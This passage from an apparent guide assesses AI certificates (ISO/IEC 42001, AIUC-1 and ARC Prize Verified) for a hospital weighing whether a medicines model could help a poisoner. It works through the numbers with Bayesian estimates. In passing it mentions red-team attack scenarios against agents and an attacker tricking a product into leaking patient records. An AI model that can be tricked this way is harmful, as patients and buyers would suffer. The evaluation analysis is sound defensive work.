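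These figures assume that the decision to test a model is unrelated to how dangerous it is. If developers who suspect danger avoid testing, a model with no published result is more likely to be dangerous than the table suggests. If certifiers publish every failure, only untested models lack a published result, and their chance of being dangerous is lower than in the table, staying at 20 per cent if the decision to test is unrelated to danger.

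A certificate that covers only other subjects leaves this one unaddressed, so the hospital should check what a certificate covers before calculating how much to believe it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. DQS, one of the firms that certify against it, describes a two-stage audit of the organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* says auditors will examine how the client assesses AI risks and will test a sample of its controls.

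None of this requires anyone to try to get a poison recipe out of the model. A well-organised company can sell a dangerous model, so the certificate would barely change the hospital's 20 per cent. The certificate is better evidence for a claim about conduct, such as the promise to investigate every wrong dose, although an auditor who checks only a sample of the controls may not check that one.

The certificate lasts three years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an auditor returns every year for a check that takes a third as long as the original audit. The developer could replace the medicines model several times in those three years without affecting the certificate. That is reasonable for a certificate of a management system, but it could mislead a buyer who thinks the certificate covers a particular model.

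The scheme's main strength is that outsiders supervise the certifiers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers, and accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow them. The Indian accreditation board NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) quotes a rule that a certifier's work for a client before the audit is free of conflict of interest only when its sole purpose is to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

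### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched this standard in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios, and an outside firm such as Schellman collects evidence about the vendor's policies and controls. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, explains that a certificate lasts 12 months and lapses unless AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. This schedule suits a product that changes often much better than a yearly visit does.

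The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, worries more about who controls the process. The vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data, and it also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors.

AIUC also helps its clients prepare. *What is AIUC-1?* (Joe Sigman, 2026), written for Schellman, describes how AIUC's team looks for gaps in a client's safeguards, works with the client to close them and then runs the tests. This probably makes the agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests the results of its own advice, which goes well beyond the preparation the ISO rule treats as free of conflict. And since clients fix their faults before the tests, a low failure rate would be weak evidence of how strict AIUC is.

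AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* casts some doubt on this, citing media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer but designs and prices policies for one in return for commission, part of which may depend on claims. Under that arrangement, the licensed insurer would pay for damage caused by a certified agent, and AIUC would lose at most part of its commission. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in commenting on a certifier, but if it is right, AIUC has much less at stake than an insurer that pays claims from its own capital.

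Announcements of AIUC-1 certificates leave out the number of failed tests, which is the figure a buyer needs most. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, reported that its products had gone through more than 2,000 scenarios, but not how many they had failed. With no failures in 2,000 independent attacks, a reader could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar attacks was below 0.15 per cent. With 40 failures, the best estimate would be 2 per cent. The scenarios may not be independent, since one kind of attack can appear in many versions, as Mindgard notes. If the 2,000 scenarios were 50 versions each of 40 attacks, and an agent that resisted one version resisted them all, a reader who saw a perfect score could be equally confident only that the failure rate was below about 7 per cent.

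Vendors can also have other roles in the scheme. UiPath contributed to the standard, and Fieldguide (2026), whose agents hold a certificate, sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. Both companies disclosed these roles, so a buyer can take them into account.

Outside supervision of the scheme is only beginning. The accounting firm Sensiba, which received full accreditation in November, had to carry out an audit under observation, but AIUC was both the observer and the accrediting body (Sensiba, 2026). In October the AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). That could eventually give the scheme some authority independent of AIUC, its owner.

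The controls that matter most for the hospital's question are the standard's guardrails against chemical and biological misuse, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in that part of the standard. The hospital would need to read the full report to find out whether anyone had tested the AI by asking for instructions for such misuse or had only read the policy against providing them.

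### Verified benchmark scores

A verified benchmark score covers much less than either of these certificates, but a reader can check it more easily. One programme that verifies scores, ARC Prize Verified, began in November 2025. The ARC Prize foundation runs the test itself on unpublished puzzles and lets tested companies display a badge beside the score.

A program can score much lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares scores on the two sets for an early version of the benchmark. A program that won a competition in 2020 scored 39 per cent on the public puzzles but only 17 per cent on the hidden ones. A newer entry scored 42 per cent on the public puzzles and 43 per cent on the hidden ones. The hidden puzzles were somewhat harder, but both programs faced the same ones, so difficulty alone can't explain why only the older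 program's score dropped.

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and discloses them. Its policy forbids sponsors from delaying or editing results. If it tests a model before release, it must publish the result within 30 days of the release. It labels the harness and promises to say when and why it leaves out a level of reasoning effort.

The policy also has weaknesses. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, so the absence of a score may mean only that it had no time or money. It runs each test only once, which calls for caution. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent interval is 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The hidden puzzles may also leak over time, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies'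 servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, but old scores have no expiry date.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | ARC Prize Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An organisation's system for managing AI | The agents or products the vendor names | One model's score on hidden puzzles, with stated settings |
| Issuer | An accredited certification body | AIUC | The ARC Prize Foundation |
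| Who pays | The organisation | The vendor | Donors, including AI companies |
| Validity | Three years, with yearly checks | 12 months, with tests at least every three | No expiry date |
| What the public sees | Usually the certificate and its scope | A badge; the vendor decides who reads the report | Scores, settings and replays or outputs, but not the hidden puzzles |

A hospital could use the ISO certificate to judge whether the supplier is well run, the AIUC-1 report to judge whether an attacker could trick the product into leaking patients' records, and the verified score to judge how well the underlying model handles unfamiliar problems. Without further evidence, none of the three would much reduce the hospital's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that the model has a poison-making ability.

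Holding several certificates doesn't solve this. The same firm, Schellman, audited UiPath for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. The two audits cover different things, so each adds information, but a buyer shouldn't treat them as two independent passes of the same test.

### Signs of a weak certificate

ISED asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It asks them to withhold details only where publishing them would help attackers or spoil the test. A reader can check a certificate against much the same list to see what is missing.

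| Sign | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| No published failures | Ask how many applicants failed at the first attempt and how many of those passed later |
| A scope set by the client | List the tools, data and patients in your own use, and compare the list with the report |
| An unnamed model version | Ask the developer to put the tested version in the contract and to give notice of any change |
| Undisclosed funding | Ask who paid for the work, who chose the certifier, and what else the developer buys from it |
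| No statement on redactions | Ask the certifier, not the developer, to confirm what the developer removed or refused to show |
| No expiry | Ask which events would end the certificate and who has to report them |

The earlier calculation shows how much these signs matter. Suppose a certifier with no published failures reports half the failures it finds as passes. Suppose also that a scope set by the client leaves out half the ways the model could help a poisoner, so the test detects 35 per cent of dangerous models instead of 70. Finally, suppose that when a certificate names no version, the hospital has a one-in-three chance of getting a different model, which the certificate gives no information about.

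| Signs present | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Unnamed version | 12% |
| No published failures | 14% |
| Scope set by the client | 15% |
| No published failures and unnamed version | 16% |
| No published failures and scope set by the client | 17% |
| All three | 18% |

With all three signs, the certificate has lowered the chance by less than two percentage points.

A missing expiry date can do as much damage. Suppose that every six months there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody finds a way to get the dangerous ability out of a model that seemed to lack it. Eighteen months after an honest pass, the chance that the model is dangerous has risen from 7 per cent to just over 20, about what the hospital assumed before it saw the certificate. The old certificate is still useful evidence, because the chance for an uncertified model would by then be 31 per cent, but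 the hospital shouldn't assume the risk is still 7 per cent.

The other two signs are harder to put into numbers. Undisclosed funding should raise the reader's estimate of how many failures the certifier reports as passes, since the developer may have captured the certifier. If there is no statement on redactions, the reader should use the figures for silence for any question the certificate leaves out.

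The table also shows that fixing only one of the three weaknesses achieves little. If the hospital persuades the developer to name the version but learns nothing about failures or scope, the chance falls only from 18 to 17 per cent. Fixing the last weakness after the other two lowers it by 4 to 7 percentage points. The hospital should therefore press for all three answers before it signs, while the developer still wants the sale.
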